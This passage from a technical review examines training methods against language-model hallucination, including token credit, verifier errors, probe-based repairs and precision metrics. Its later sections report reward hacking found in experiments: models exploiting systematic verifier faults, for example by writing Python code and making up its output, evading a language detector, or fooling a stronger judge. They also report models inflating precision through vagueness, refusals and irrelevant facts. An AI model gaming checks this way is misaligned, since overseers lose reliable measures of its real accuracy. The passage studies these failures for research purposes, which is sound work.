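| 0 | 0 | 91.3 / 92.2 | 78.2 / 36.1 | 86.0 / 64.0 |
| 0.3 | +56 | 84.0 / 93.2 | 40.6 / 62.4 | 56.0 / 81.3 |
| 1 | +186 | 76.3 / 90.2 | 49.6 / 77.4 | 72.2 / 89.8 |

With no credit for supported tokens, answers became less faithful and less informative than with balanced credit. With a fixed credit, the model wrote longer answers on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval but made many more errors. Faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval was only six points above the untrained model's 34.6 when the fixed credit was 0.3. Errors increased because a long answer with a few of them still earns a large positive reward. In the example, the total credit of +56 is four times the total penalty.

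The exact balance also did better than nearby settings. On FinLLM-Eval, halving the credit lowered faithfulness from 92.5 to 87.5 and informativeness from 57.9 to 43.4. Doubling it lowered them to 90.2 and 54.1. But the results don't follow a smooth curve. On two datasets, an advantage of 0.3 led to lower faithfulness than an advantage of 1. This is hard to explain by padding and may reflect chance differences between runs.

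Li and colleagues present the fixed settings as a stand-in for RLFH's rewards. The two are only loosely similar, because RLFH gives one reward per claim rather than one per token. RLFH also uses a critic, which changes which tokens the reward is attributed to.

### The wrong token and the choice before it

The false word in "Alan Turing was born in London in 1911" is "1911", but the model may have made its mistake one word earlier, at the second "in". After "born in London in", a year is almost the only natural continuation. A model that can't reliably produce the correct year could have ended the sentence after "London".

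PPO can teach this, because its advantages include the rewards that follow a token. Suppose the policy has written "Alan Turing was born in London" and is equally likely to stop or to continue with "in". If it continues, it gives the right year 30% of the time. A right year earns +1, a wrong one −1, and stopping earns 0. After "in", the expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Before the choice, it is halfway between that and 0, or −0.2. If the critic has learned these values, each choice gets the difference between the expected reward before and after it:

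| Choice | Expected before | Expected after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after "London" | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Continue with "in" | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Then write a wrong year | −0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Then write the right year | −0.4 | +1 | +1.4 |

PPO makes "in" less likely because starting a date lowers the expected reward for this model. If the model gave the right year 90% of the time, the same calculation would give "in" an advantage of +0.4. The policy can therefore learn to include a year only when the year is likely to be correct.

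With $\lambda = 0.95$, the value that RLFH uses, "in" also gets 95% of the difference for the year that comes after it. Its advantage is then −0.77 when the year is wrong and +1.13 when it is right, which still averages −0.2. The critic's estimates won't be this accurate in practice, and a poor critic could penalise the wrong tokens.

Another reason RLFH depends on this mechanism is that the reward goes on the last token of a claim, which isn't always the token that's wrong. If the Turing answer said "In 1935 he described an abstract machine", the penalty would fall near the end of the sentence, and PPO would have to carry it back to the incorrect "1935". Wen and colleagues didn't measure how much of the penalty reached earlier tokens, so their results show only that the method worked as a whole.

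BALTO doesn't penalise earlier tokens for a later error. The second "in" is neutral and gets an advantage of zero whether the year is right or wrong. "Born" gets a small positive advantage because it belongs to the true claim about London. This amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$ in PPO's formula and dropping the critic, which ignores each token's effect on later ones. BALTO can still make "1911" less likely, and the model may learn to write "1912" or something vaguer, such as "in the early twentieth century". The advantages don't directly discourage the model from starting the date, though changes in its shared parameters could have that effect.

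FSPO falls in between. It penalizes every token in the false sentence, including "in", but not an earlier sentence that made the error likely, such as "Turing won three major prizes", after which the model has to name three. A single score for the whole answer also applies to those earlier sentences. If answers that say Turing won three prizes fail more often than others, GRPO gradually makes the model less likely to say so. This signal is noisy, but purely local methods lack it.

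Li and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using BALTO's token values as rewards in PPO. Earlier tokens would then also be penalised for later errors, and the credit and penalties within an answer would no longer have to sum to zero. They haven't tested how well the critic would work with these rewards.

### Errors the model is sure of

Even when the right token is found, training may not change its probability much. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. An update pushes the chosen token's logit in proportion to $A_t(1-p)$, where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and $p$ is its probability. With an advantage of −1, this product is −0.5 for "1911" if the model gave it a probability of 50%, but only −0.01 if the probability was 99%.

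*DEEPO* (Zhuang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images and video. It argues that reinforcement learning against hallucination has a general weakness, because the gradient on the logits approaches zero as the model becomes certain. The paper shows that the expected squared size of this gradient is $1-\sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The method therefore gives penalties more weight where the model is confident, up to a cap, and gives rewards less weight there.

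BALTO has no such correction, so its fixed penalty of −1 has the least effect on the errors the model is most confident about. The extra weight is risky because it would also magnify a mistaken penalty on a fact the model knows well. If a confident error appears in all of the sampled answers and they all score the same, GRPO has no advantage to magnify, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting can't help in that case.

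### Rewarding the model for repairing a claim

A model can also retract a doubtful claim after stating it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to do this. Their feedback comes from probes, which are small classifiers applied to the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. A probe may detect uncertainty about "1911" even if the model states the year without hedging.

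The probes learned from labels by a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with web searches. Training then worked in four steps:

1. Gemma writes a long answer to a question about, for example, law or biology.
2. One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If that probability is high, the policy sees the claim again in a separate prompt and has to maintain, retract or correct it.
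4. Another probe scores the response. A retraction scores well if it identifies the doubtful claim and withdraws it, and a correction scores well if it replaces the error with a specific, true statement.

The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original model, one for readability and one for staying on topic. The reward applies to the repair, so the original false claim gets no penalty. Because retracting is easier than correcting, Prasad and colleagues also steered the policy toward 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations.

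When answering users, the full system writes 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim, inserts the best one into the answer and continues from there. It produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, according to Gemini. That figure has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors to begin with | 10 |
| The rest of the answer becomes more accurate once it contains repairs | 35 |
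| Repairs fix or withdraw errors | 13 |

Only the first part remains if the model runs without the probes. This part is a side effect, since training never rewarded the original answers. Answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't come from saying less. The largest part comes from the inserted repairs, which seem to make the model more careful as it continues. Much of that effect doesn't need training, as the original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and its own repairs inserted.

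When the system inserted repairs, 85% of the claims that the probes flagged were false, but the probes found only 56% of the false claims. The policy corrected 22% of the errors that the probes caught and properly withdrew another 36%. It therefore corrected or withdrew about a third of all the errors in the text (0.56 × 0.58).

The main benefit of using probes is their lower cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. But the probes learned to imitate Gemini's verdicts, and Gemini also judged the final answers, so both training and evaluation could miss errors that Gemini tends to accept. Prasad and colleagues checked Gemini's labels by hand to reduce that risk.

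## What happens to training when an error is located wrongly?

Training acts on the verifier's labels whether they are right or wrong. Random mistakes mostly add noise and shrink the difference in how training treats true and false words. If the verifier makes the same mistake every time, the policy can learn from it, for example by writing more false statements of the kind the verifier accepts. Most experiments on this question use mathematics or code, where a program can determine the right answer. Only a few involve training against hallucination.

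### Five faults in the Turing answer

Suppose BALTO trains on the Turing biography, with a penalty of −1 for each wrong token and a small credit for each supported one. A perfect verifier would mark only "1911" as wrong.

The pipeline can miss an error by never extracting the claim about the year, in which case "1911" gets an advantage of zero. It can also extract the claim and wrongly accept it. "1911" then counts as a supported token and gets the same credit as "London", provided the answer contains another flagged error to balance the credit. The effect is larger in GRPO with a pass-or-fail score. If eight answers each contain one error and the verifier misses it in one of them, every token of that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, including the wrong token.

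When a false alarm penalizes a correct word, such as "Cambridge", training shifts probability from it to other words the model might have written there, such as "Oxford". This can make a new error more likely.

When the marked span is too wide, training penalizes the error but also penalizes several correct words around it. For example, the verifier might mark the whole claim about the year instead of just "1911".

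A verdict can also be applied to the wrong words, which causes both a miss and a false alarm. BALTO's verifier copies out the part of the answer it marks as wrong, and a program searches the answer for that text. If an exact search fails, Li and colleagues have the program ignore differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation. The program then finds the tokens that contain the matching characters. Suppose an answer correctly says that Turing described his machine in 1936 and wrongly says that he received his doctorate in 1936 (it was 1938). If the verifier copies out only "1936" and the search stops at the first match, training penalizes the true date instead of the false one. Copying out "doctorate in 1936" would prevent this, but would also penalize two correct words.

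The fifth fault is punishing a true claim because the verifier has no evidence for it. Li and colleagues instruct their verifier to treat any statement missing from the supplied documents as a fabrication, which is right if the aim is faithfulness to those documents. If the aim is factuality, the same rule wrongly penalizes true but obscure statements. A web search fails on the same kinds of claims every time, so the errors don't average out.

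### How random errors weaken the signal

The simplest case to calculate is a penalty of 1 for every flagged token and nothing for the rest. Suppose the verifier misses a wrong token with probability $m$ and flags a correct one with probability $f$, whatever the token is. The average rewards are then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{wrong}] = -(1-m), \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{correct}] = -f.$$

The difference between them is what steers the policy toward correct tokens:

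$$-f - \big(-(1-m)\big) = 1 - m - f.$$

This contrast is 1 with a perfect verifier and falls to 0.85 when $m$ is 10% and $f$ is 5%. If $m$ and $f$ add up to 1, the verifier flags right and wrong tokens equally often, so its flags carry no information. If they add up to more than 1, training favors the wrong tokens.

The same factor appears in Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, who study one verdict per answer. Let $R^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde R$ be the verifier's verdict on the same scale. Then

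$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1-m-f)\,R^* + m.$$

The added constant $m$ does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. Token penalties also have a constant, the average penalty $f$ on each correct token, but its total grows with the length of the answer. When $f$ is 5%, a true passage with 20 fact-stating tokens receives the same average penalty as one wrong token that the verifier always catches. Training with an algorithm that counts future rewards, such as PPO, therefore favors ending the answer early.

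A method that looks only at the current token avoids this pressure toward short answers. The penalty also doesn't affect the choice between words that state a fact, since it applies equally to all of them. But it doesn't apply to words that state nothing checkable, so after "Turing was a" it slightly favors "remarkable" over "British".

The 500-token answer from earlier has 14 wrong tokens and 186 in supported claims. At the same rates, the verifier flags about 12.6 of the wrong tokens and 9.3 of the supported ones. Because supported tokens far outnumber wrong ones, about 42% of the penalties fall on supported tokens, even though the verifier misjudges only 5% of them.

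The share of penalties that fall on true tokens grows as the policy improves. If training halves the number of wrong tokens to 7 and the other 7 become supported, the verifier flags 6.3 wrong tokens and 9.7 true ones. The contrast is still 0.85, so on average the update points the same way, but most penalties now fall on true tokens, and training needs more answers to average out the noise.

### BALTO with deliberately wrong labels

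Li and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by training Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, their set of financial questions, with altered labels. In one run, they dropped 20% of the wrong-token labels at random. In another, they relabeled 20% of the supported tokens as wrong. In a third, they penalized every token of a false claim instead of only the smallest wrong part.

| Labels used in training | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined score |
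|---|---|---|---|
| As the verifier gave them | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens flagged | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| Whole false claims penalized | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that flagging true tokens does more damage than missing false ones. This is correct at equal rates, but in the 500-token example, rates of 20% amount to about 3 missed tokens and 37 false alarms. The misses lowered performance by 4.9 points and the false alarms by 20.4, so each missed token did roughly three times as much damage as each false alarm. That ratio is only a rough guide, because it assumes that damage grows in proportion to the number of mistakes and that the example resembles the real answers. A run with equal numbers of the two mistakes would give a fairer comparison.

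*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a more even comparison. In a code generation experiment, two simulated verifiers had the same contrast of 0.3. Training reached a score of 14.6 with the verifier whose errors were mostly misses and 16.0 with the one whose errors were mostly false alarms, compared with 20.8 with correct verdicts. The verifiers judged whole programs, so the result may not apply to verdicts on single tokens.

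The test with 20% false alarms is also harsher than BALTO's normal conditions. Based on the human check of its verifier, we estimated earlier that about 74% of wrong tokens get flagged and about 77% of flagged tokens are wrong. In the example, that means about three false alarms per answer, or 1.7% of the supported tokens. Under the pessimistic estimate, in which only 40% of flagged tokens are wrong, about 8% of the supported tokens are false alarms. The verifier's own errors were present in all four runs, so 53.6 isn't the score that perfect labels would produce.

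The loss from false alarms is surprisingly large, because BALTO's balancing rule should partly protect supported tokens. Relabeling 37 supported tokens as errors raises the number of flagged tokens from 14 to 51. If the credit follows the new labels, each of the remaining 149 supported tokens gets an advantage of +0.34 instead of +0.075. The average advantage over all 186 truly supported tokens, including the 37 that are penalized, is still +0.075.

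The false alarms do increase noise. If the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, the variance of the update rises from about 15 to about 69 times that of a single token. Informativeness fell to 43.4, below the 57.9 of the normal run. Noise that only slowed training would not explain this drop, because the model should then have stayed closer to its untrained state, with low faithfulness and high informativeness. The false alarms seem to have made the model give less information as well as learn less, and the balancing rule didn't prevent it.

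Penalizing whole claims lowered the score by 15 points, even though all the extra penalties fell inside claims that the verifier had judged false. In a sentence about a fall in revenue, for example, the extra penalties always apply to the words that introduce the figure, so the policy may learn to avoid the subject. Informativeness fell by 11 points, which fits this explanation, but faithfulness also fell by 10. The result suggests that BALTO's own fallback of marking whole claims could also harm training.

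These comparisons all come from one model and one dataset, without repeated runs or margins of error. The verifier used in training again scored the results, so errors it always fails to detect are not counted.

### Four wrong labels in Mask-DPO

In Mask-DPO, the effect of a wrong label depends on whether the sentence is in the preferred or the rejected answer. This gives four possible mistakes:

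| Mistake | Answer | With the right label | With the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Preferred | False sentence left out | False sentence pushed up |
| False alarm | Preferred | True sentence pushed up | True sentence left out |
| Miss | Rejected | False sentence pushed down | False sentence left out |
| False alarm | Rejected | True sentence left out | True sentence pushed down |

Mask-DPO trains only on sentences labeled true in the preferred answer and sentences labeled false in the rejected one. A wrong label reverses the signal in two cases: training favors a false sentence in the preferred answer if it is labeled true, and discourages a true sentence in the rejected answer if it is labeled false. The opposite mistakes, labeling a true sentence in the preferred answer false or a false sentence in the rejected answer true, only remove a useful signal, because training ignores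 the sentence. Plain DPO has no sentence labels, so it favors any false sentence in the preferred answer and discourages any true sentence in the rejected one. A wrong label in Mask-DPO therefore can't push a sentence in a direction that plain DPO wouldn't.

Suppose that 75 of 100 sentences in preferred answers are true, 25 of 100 in rejected answers are true, and the annotator misjudges 10% of true sentences and 10% of false ones. Plain DPO pushes up 25 false sentences and pushes down 25 true ones. Mask-DPO reduces both figures to 2.5, but the annotator's mistakes also make it leave out 7.5 true sentences in the preferred answers and 7.5 false ones in the rejected answers.

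A wrong label in Mask-DPO stays wrong every time training uses that preference pair. In reinforcement learning, the verifier keeps judging new answers, so its random mistakes can cancel out over time.

### Choosing the best answer also chooses missed errors

The calculation above assumes that wrong labels are as common in the chosen pairs as in the rest of the answers. They are probably more common, because Gu and colleagues use the same labels to choose the best and worst of 32 answers. An answer can be ranked best because it is accurate or because the annotator missed its errors.

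Suppose, as an extreme case, that every answer contains exactly one false sentence and the annotator misses 10% of these sentences, with no false alarms. The chance that it catches the error in all 32 answers is $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, the annotator finds no error in at least one answer, and the selection step picks such an answer as the preferred one. Nearly all the errors in the preferred answers are therefore ones the annotator missed, even though it misses only 10% overall. Mask-DPO then makes the model more likely to produce those false sentences.

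Real answers differ in quality, which weakens the effect. If 10% of answers have no errors and the rest contain one false sentence each, on average about 3.2 of the 32 are perfect and another 2.9 only look perfect. A random choice among the answers that look perfect picks one with a missed error nearly half the time.

Choosing the worst answer has the opposite bias. Among answers with the same number of false sentences, the one with the most false alarms scores lowest and becomes the rejected answer. Selection therefore concentrates misses in the preferred answers and false alarms in the rejected ones, which are the two cases that reverse the training signal.

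Sampling more answers makes this worse. In the extreme case, the chance of picking a missed error is 57% with 8 answers and 97% with 32. Any method that keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs has the same problem, including the best-of-32 repairs of Prasad and colleagues. The bias may also help explain why Mask-DPO's gain was much larger when measured with ANAH-v2, which was also used to choose the pairs, than with FActScore, though the two scales differ for other reasons too.

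### Mistakes that the policy can learn

Random and systematic verifier mistakes can have very different effects on training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by giving a verifier specific faults. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers. A program provided every correct result, so they could track real accuracy along with the rewards. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

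| Fault in the verifier | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random misses or false alarms, at 20% or 50% | Slower rise, mostly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts results close to the right number | Stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising early |
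| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

Systematic false alarms mostly delayed training, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. But if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy can't avoid rejection and gets no useful signal there.

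Systematic misses were more harmful. The verifier that accepted nearly correct answers was rewarding almost every answer by about step 50, so the policy had nothing left to learn from. Accuracy didn't fall, because a nearly correct answer still requires most of the right steps.

The difference between "Certainly" and "python" comes from what else the model does when it writes those words. In the first case it put "Certainly!" in front of an otherwise normal calculation. In the second it wrote Python code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger $t$:

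$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

$S_t$ is the set of those answers, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give answer $y$. If $C(t)$ is negative and the trigger is already common before training, rewarding it leads to collapse. If $C(t)$ is negative but the trigger is rare, the trigger tends to disappear before it does any harm. If $C(t)$ is positive, accuracy usually stops rising early.

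The overall error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first than the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model toward estimates that were too high or too low.

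A factual verifier could have similar faults. If it accepted "1911" as close enough to 1912, like the verifier that accepted near misses, training would do little to teach the policy exact dates. If it accepted any claim it couldn't disprove, it would reward invented prizes. The job titles that Roit and colleagues' entailment model accepted are a milder case, because training left them in place without clearly increasing them. True claims without evidence cause the opposite error, as the correct answers in English did, because the verifier penalizes them. The policy can avoid the penalty by writing about well-documented things, which raises its score without making its other knowledge more accurate.

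Gupta and Joshi found the same pattern across their survey, with exceptions on both sides. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%. So random errors can do harm, and some models tolerate them better than others.

The survey also covers training in which a judge checks answers against a list of criteria, which is closer to checking claims. When a weak judge graded medical answers, 39% of the policy's newly credited criteria were credited wrongly early in training, and 65% later on. There was no such increase with a stronger judge.

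### Leaving doubtful labels out

A verifier can abstain when it is unsure, giving the doubtful words neither a penalty nor a credit. This prevents some false alarms but also causes the verifier to miss some errors it would have flagged correctly. Suppose abstaining lowers the false-alarm rate in the 500-token example from 5% to 1% and raises the miss rate from 10% to 40%. The verifier then flags 8.4 wrong tokens and 1.9 true ones, so 82% of its flags are right instead of 58%. But the contrast drops from 0.85 to 0.59, and the model learns more slowly from each answer.

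BALTO's tests suggest that when the verifier can't isolate the wrong part of a claim, skipping the claim may be better than penalizing all of it. Missing a fifth of the wrong tokens lowered performance by 5 points, while penalizing whole claims lowered it by 15. This evidence is inconclusive because the second test penalized every false claim in full, including those with an obvious wrong word. The effect would also depend on how many claims the verifier skipped.

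Giving doubtful labels less weight may work better than discarding them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained on mathematics problems by treating its own most common answer to each as correct. A second program checked the answers, but only 25% to 39% of those it approved were right. Using its verdicts to adjust the weight of each vote improved results for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made results worse.

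Abstaining is risky if the verifier always abstains on the same kind of claim, because the policy can then make such claims without penalty. A neutral label then has the same effect as consistently missing the errors in those claims. The repair training of Prasad and colleagues has this limit, because it never prompts the policy to repair a kind of error that the probes don't flag.

### Correcting for known error rates

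If the error rates are known, training can adjust the rewards so that random mistakes cancel out on average. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this for whole answers. The "backward" correction replaces the verdict with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - m}{1-m-f},$$

which averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. It needs both rates, and it magnifies the noise when the denominator is small. The "forward" correction needs only the false-alarm rate. It gives an accepted answer a weight of $f$ and a rejected one a weight of $-(1-f)$.

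Applied to tokens, the forward correction would give −0.95 to a flagged token and +0.05 to an unflagged one when $f$ is 5%. A correct token, flagged 5% of the time, would then average $-0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0$, which removes the penalty that favored short answers. A wrong token, flagged 90% of the time, would average −0.85, so the gap between correct and wrong tokens stays the same. Cai and colleagues tested the correction only on verdicts about whole answers.

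One test used a simulated verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in other formats, so its errors weren't purely random. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6 after training without a correction. It averaged 31.2 after training with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one.

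The gains were smaller when Cai and colleagues used a real verifier, a program that often rejects correct answers because of their format. They estimated its false-alarm rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. The forward correction raised the average scores of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with the uncorrected program, but the reported ranges overlap for two of them.

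GRPO measures each score relative to its group, which undoes any earlier correction that only shifts and rescales the scores, so Cai and colleagues apply their correction afterward. They found that the backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates, while the forward correction was much less sensitive to a wrong estimate.

Both corrections assume that mistakes don't depend on what the answer says. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that broke this assumption by using the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. The forward correction failed in that experiment even when it used the true error rates. A factual verifier that shares the policy's false beliefs would make the same kind of mistake, and its average error rate wouldn't show which verdicts are wrong.

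### Updating the verifier during training

An error rate measured before training may not hold later, because training changes what the policy writes. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That comparison was between different models. They consider a similar decline within a single training run likely but largely unmeasured for verifiers that have a trusted answer to compare with.

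One remedy is to retrain the verifier on outputs it wrongly accepted. The survey describes a test of this on a judge that sometimes accepted empty or meaningless answers. Across ten runs, retraining cut the average number of such acceptances from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that these errors had caused on two datasets. But a new search found other phrases that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The test covered only one combination of policy and judge, so one round of retraining may not be enough for others.

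Another remedy is to use a slow, accurate verifier for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a perfect one. In the cases where accuracy had stopped rising early, using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps was enough to keep it rising. For "python", they had to use it every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so it could still exploit the verifier's fault.

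For factual answers, the accurate verifier could be a full web search or a person. Either would be expensive, and neither is perfect.

### Testing with a different verifier

A second verifier can reveal mistakes that the first one misses. If the training score keeps rising while the second verifier's score stalls or falls, the policy may be exploiting the first verifier. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the second score alongside the training reward. They also recommend measuring misses and false alarms separately on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

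The second verifier has to make different mistakes from the first. According to the survey, the errors of nine leading language models overlapped so much that their verdicts were worth only about two independent votes. In another experiment, a policy trained by one judge also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to measure its real quality. Two factual verifiers that rely on the same web pages could fail in the same way.

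Mask-DPO could also use independent verifiers during training. Gu and colleagues used ANAH-v2 both to choose the best and worst answers and to label their sentences for the mask. If an independent annotator did the labeling, it would still catch most of the errors that the first had missed. In the extreme example with 32 answers, an independent annotator with the same 10% miss rate would leave only about a tenth of the false sentences in the preferred answers unmasked, instead of nearly all of them.

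People can also check a sample of the labels, but this makes false alarms much easier to count than misses. In the 500-token example, with 10% misses and 5% false alarms, about four in ten flagged tokens are false alarms, so even a small sample of flags will contain many of them. Only about one in 127 unflagged tokens that state a fact is a missed error, and a checker who looks only at flagged tokens will find none of these.

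## Do models trained this way become more accurate, or do they just say less?

Both happen, and factual precision alone doesn't distinguish them. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true, so an answer with one claim and an answer with fifty both score 100% if every claim is correct. A model can therefore raise its score without gaining any knowledge, by stating only the claims in which it has the most confidence.

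Several methods described so far had the side effect of making models say less. Roit and colleagues' summaries became shorter, Mask-DPO's biographies lost correct facts along with false ones, RLFH's model wrote about fewer people, and BALTO's answers were often less informative than the untrained model's.

Suppose a model could make ten claims about Turing. Four have a 95% chance of being right, three have a 70% chance and three have a 40% chance. If it states all ten, on average 7.1 are correct, a precision of 71%. If it leaves out the three least likely to be right, 5.9 of the remaining 7 are correct (84%). If it states only the four safest, precision rises to 95%, but the reader gets 3.8 correct claims instead of 7.1.

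Saying less can raise precision substantially. *Only Say What You Know* checked the claims in a model's reasoning steps and had GPT-5 rewrite 1,000 answers to leave out or tone down anything that came from unreliable steps. Average precision rose from 67.8% to 79.8%, even though 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing new.

### Ways to raise precision without knowing more

Each strategy needs its own measurement, because a count that exposes one can miss another.

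| Strategy | Example for Turing | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | Gives his profession and stops | Supported claims per answer |
| Vaguer wording | "Born in the early twentieth century" | A checklist of specific facts |
| Refusals | "I don't have reliable information" | Share of questions declined, and correct answers out of all questions |
| Irrelevant facts | The history of Cambridge | A relevance check on each claim, or a comparison of whole answers |

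Counting supported claims doesn't reveal vague wording, because "born in the early twentieth century" and "born in 1912" each count as one supported claim. Obvious or repeated facts can also raise the count. *Core* (2024) therefore proposes testing whether answers made up of such facts can inflate a precision score.

Refusals distort any score that leaves out declined questions. Amatya and colleagues tested a model trained with KnowRL, a method that rewards correct answers to short questions and gives some credit for declining. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the model declined 10.2% before training and 93.0% after. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, but the number of correct answers fell from 9 out of 449 to 2 out of 35.

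Irrelevant facts are harder to count, because somebody has to judge what belongs in an answer. Amatya and colleagues had a language model filter out irrelevant claims, and two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions. Among the claims where the two agreed, 99% of those the model kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. A relevance filter can therefore overstate how much of an answer is irrelevant.

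### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance together

Chen and colleagues saw the last of these strategies in an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025, revised July 2026). They asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

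Their reward has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the judge prefers the answer to a reference}].$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The judge is the untrained model, which writes its own answer to the question and compares the two answers. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

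In a hypothetical example, one answer to the question about Wildes is about him and makes 20 claims, of which 17 are supported. Another is about immigration law and makes 30 claims, of which 27 are supported. The judge prefers only the first to the reference answer.

| $\lambda$ (detail) | $\mu$ (relevance) | Answer about Wildes | Answer about immigration law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.810 | 0.871 |
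| 0 | 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.871 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.938 | 0.904 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.199 | 1.204 |

The relevance term puts the right answer ahead, but a large weight on detail reverses the order again. Relevance has a weight of 0.1, so it can make up for a difference of at most 0.1 in the other terms. If all 30 claims in the answer about immigration law were correct, it would score at least 0.968 and rank first in every row.

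Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but Amatya and colleagues point out that this also gives longer answers a higher score at the same precision. An answer with one correct claim and no errors scores 0.5, and one with fifty scores 0.98. With $\lambda = 0$, adding a claim raises the expected reward when its chance of being right is above $F/(T+1)$. For an answer without errors, this threshold is 50% with one claim, 91% with ten and 98% with fifty. Under ordinary precision, another claim could never raise the score of an answer without errors.

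### What Chen and colleagues' training changed

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions written by a larger model, Llama 4. For each of 3,000 questions, the smaller model wrote ten answers, each with a chain of reasoning, and then learned to imitate the most precise one. It trained on the other 4,000 with a form of GRPO, writing four answers to each question. For comparison, the researchers trained another version with DPO, using pairs of answers chosen for precision and matched for length.

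They tested the models on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. These are the averages:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Imitation only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The GRPO model's hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, was 23.1 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. Its answers contained 23% more supported claims, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, so by these counts the improvement did not come only from leaving claims out.

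The gain in detail was uneven. Supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard, a set of especially hard questions, but by less than one claim on LongFact and FAVA. The untrained model's six results average 24.1 rather than the reported 23.5, which would make the overall increase about 20%.

DPO reached almost the same precision as GRPO and also added supported claims, but the judge, GPT-4o, usually preferred the untrained model's answers. The GRPO model won slightly more than half of its comparisons with the untrained model, and its win rate ranged from 47.1% on Factory-Hard to 65.2% on LongFact. The claim of "no loss of helpfulness" is therefore true on average but not on every benchmark.

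Chen and colleagues then varied the weights in the GRPO reward:

| Reward | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
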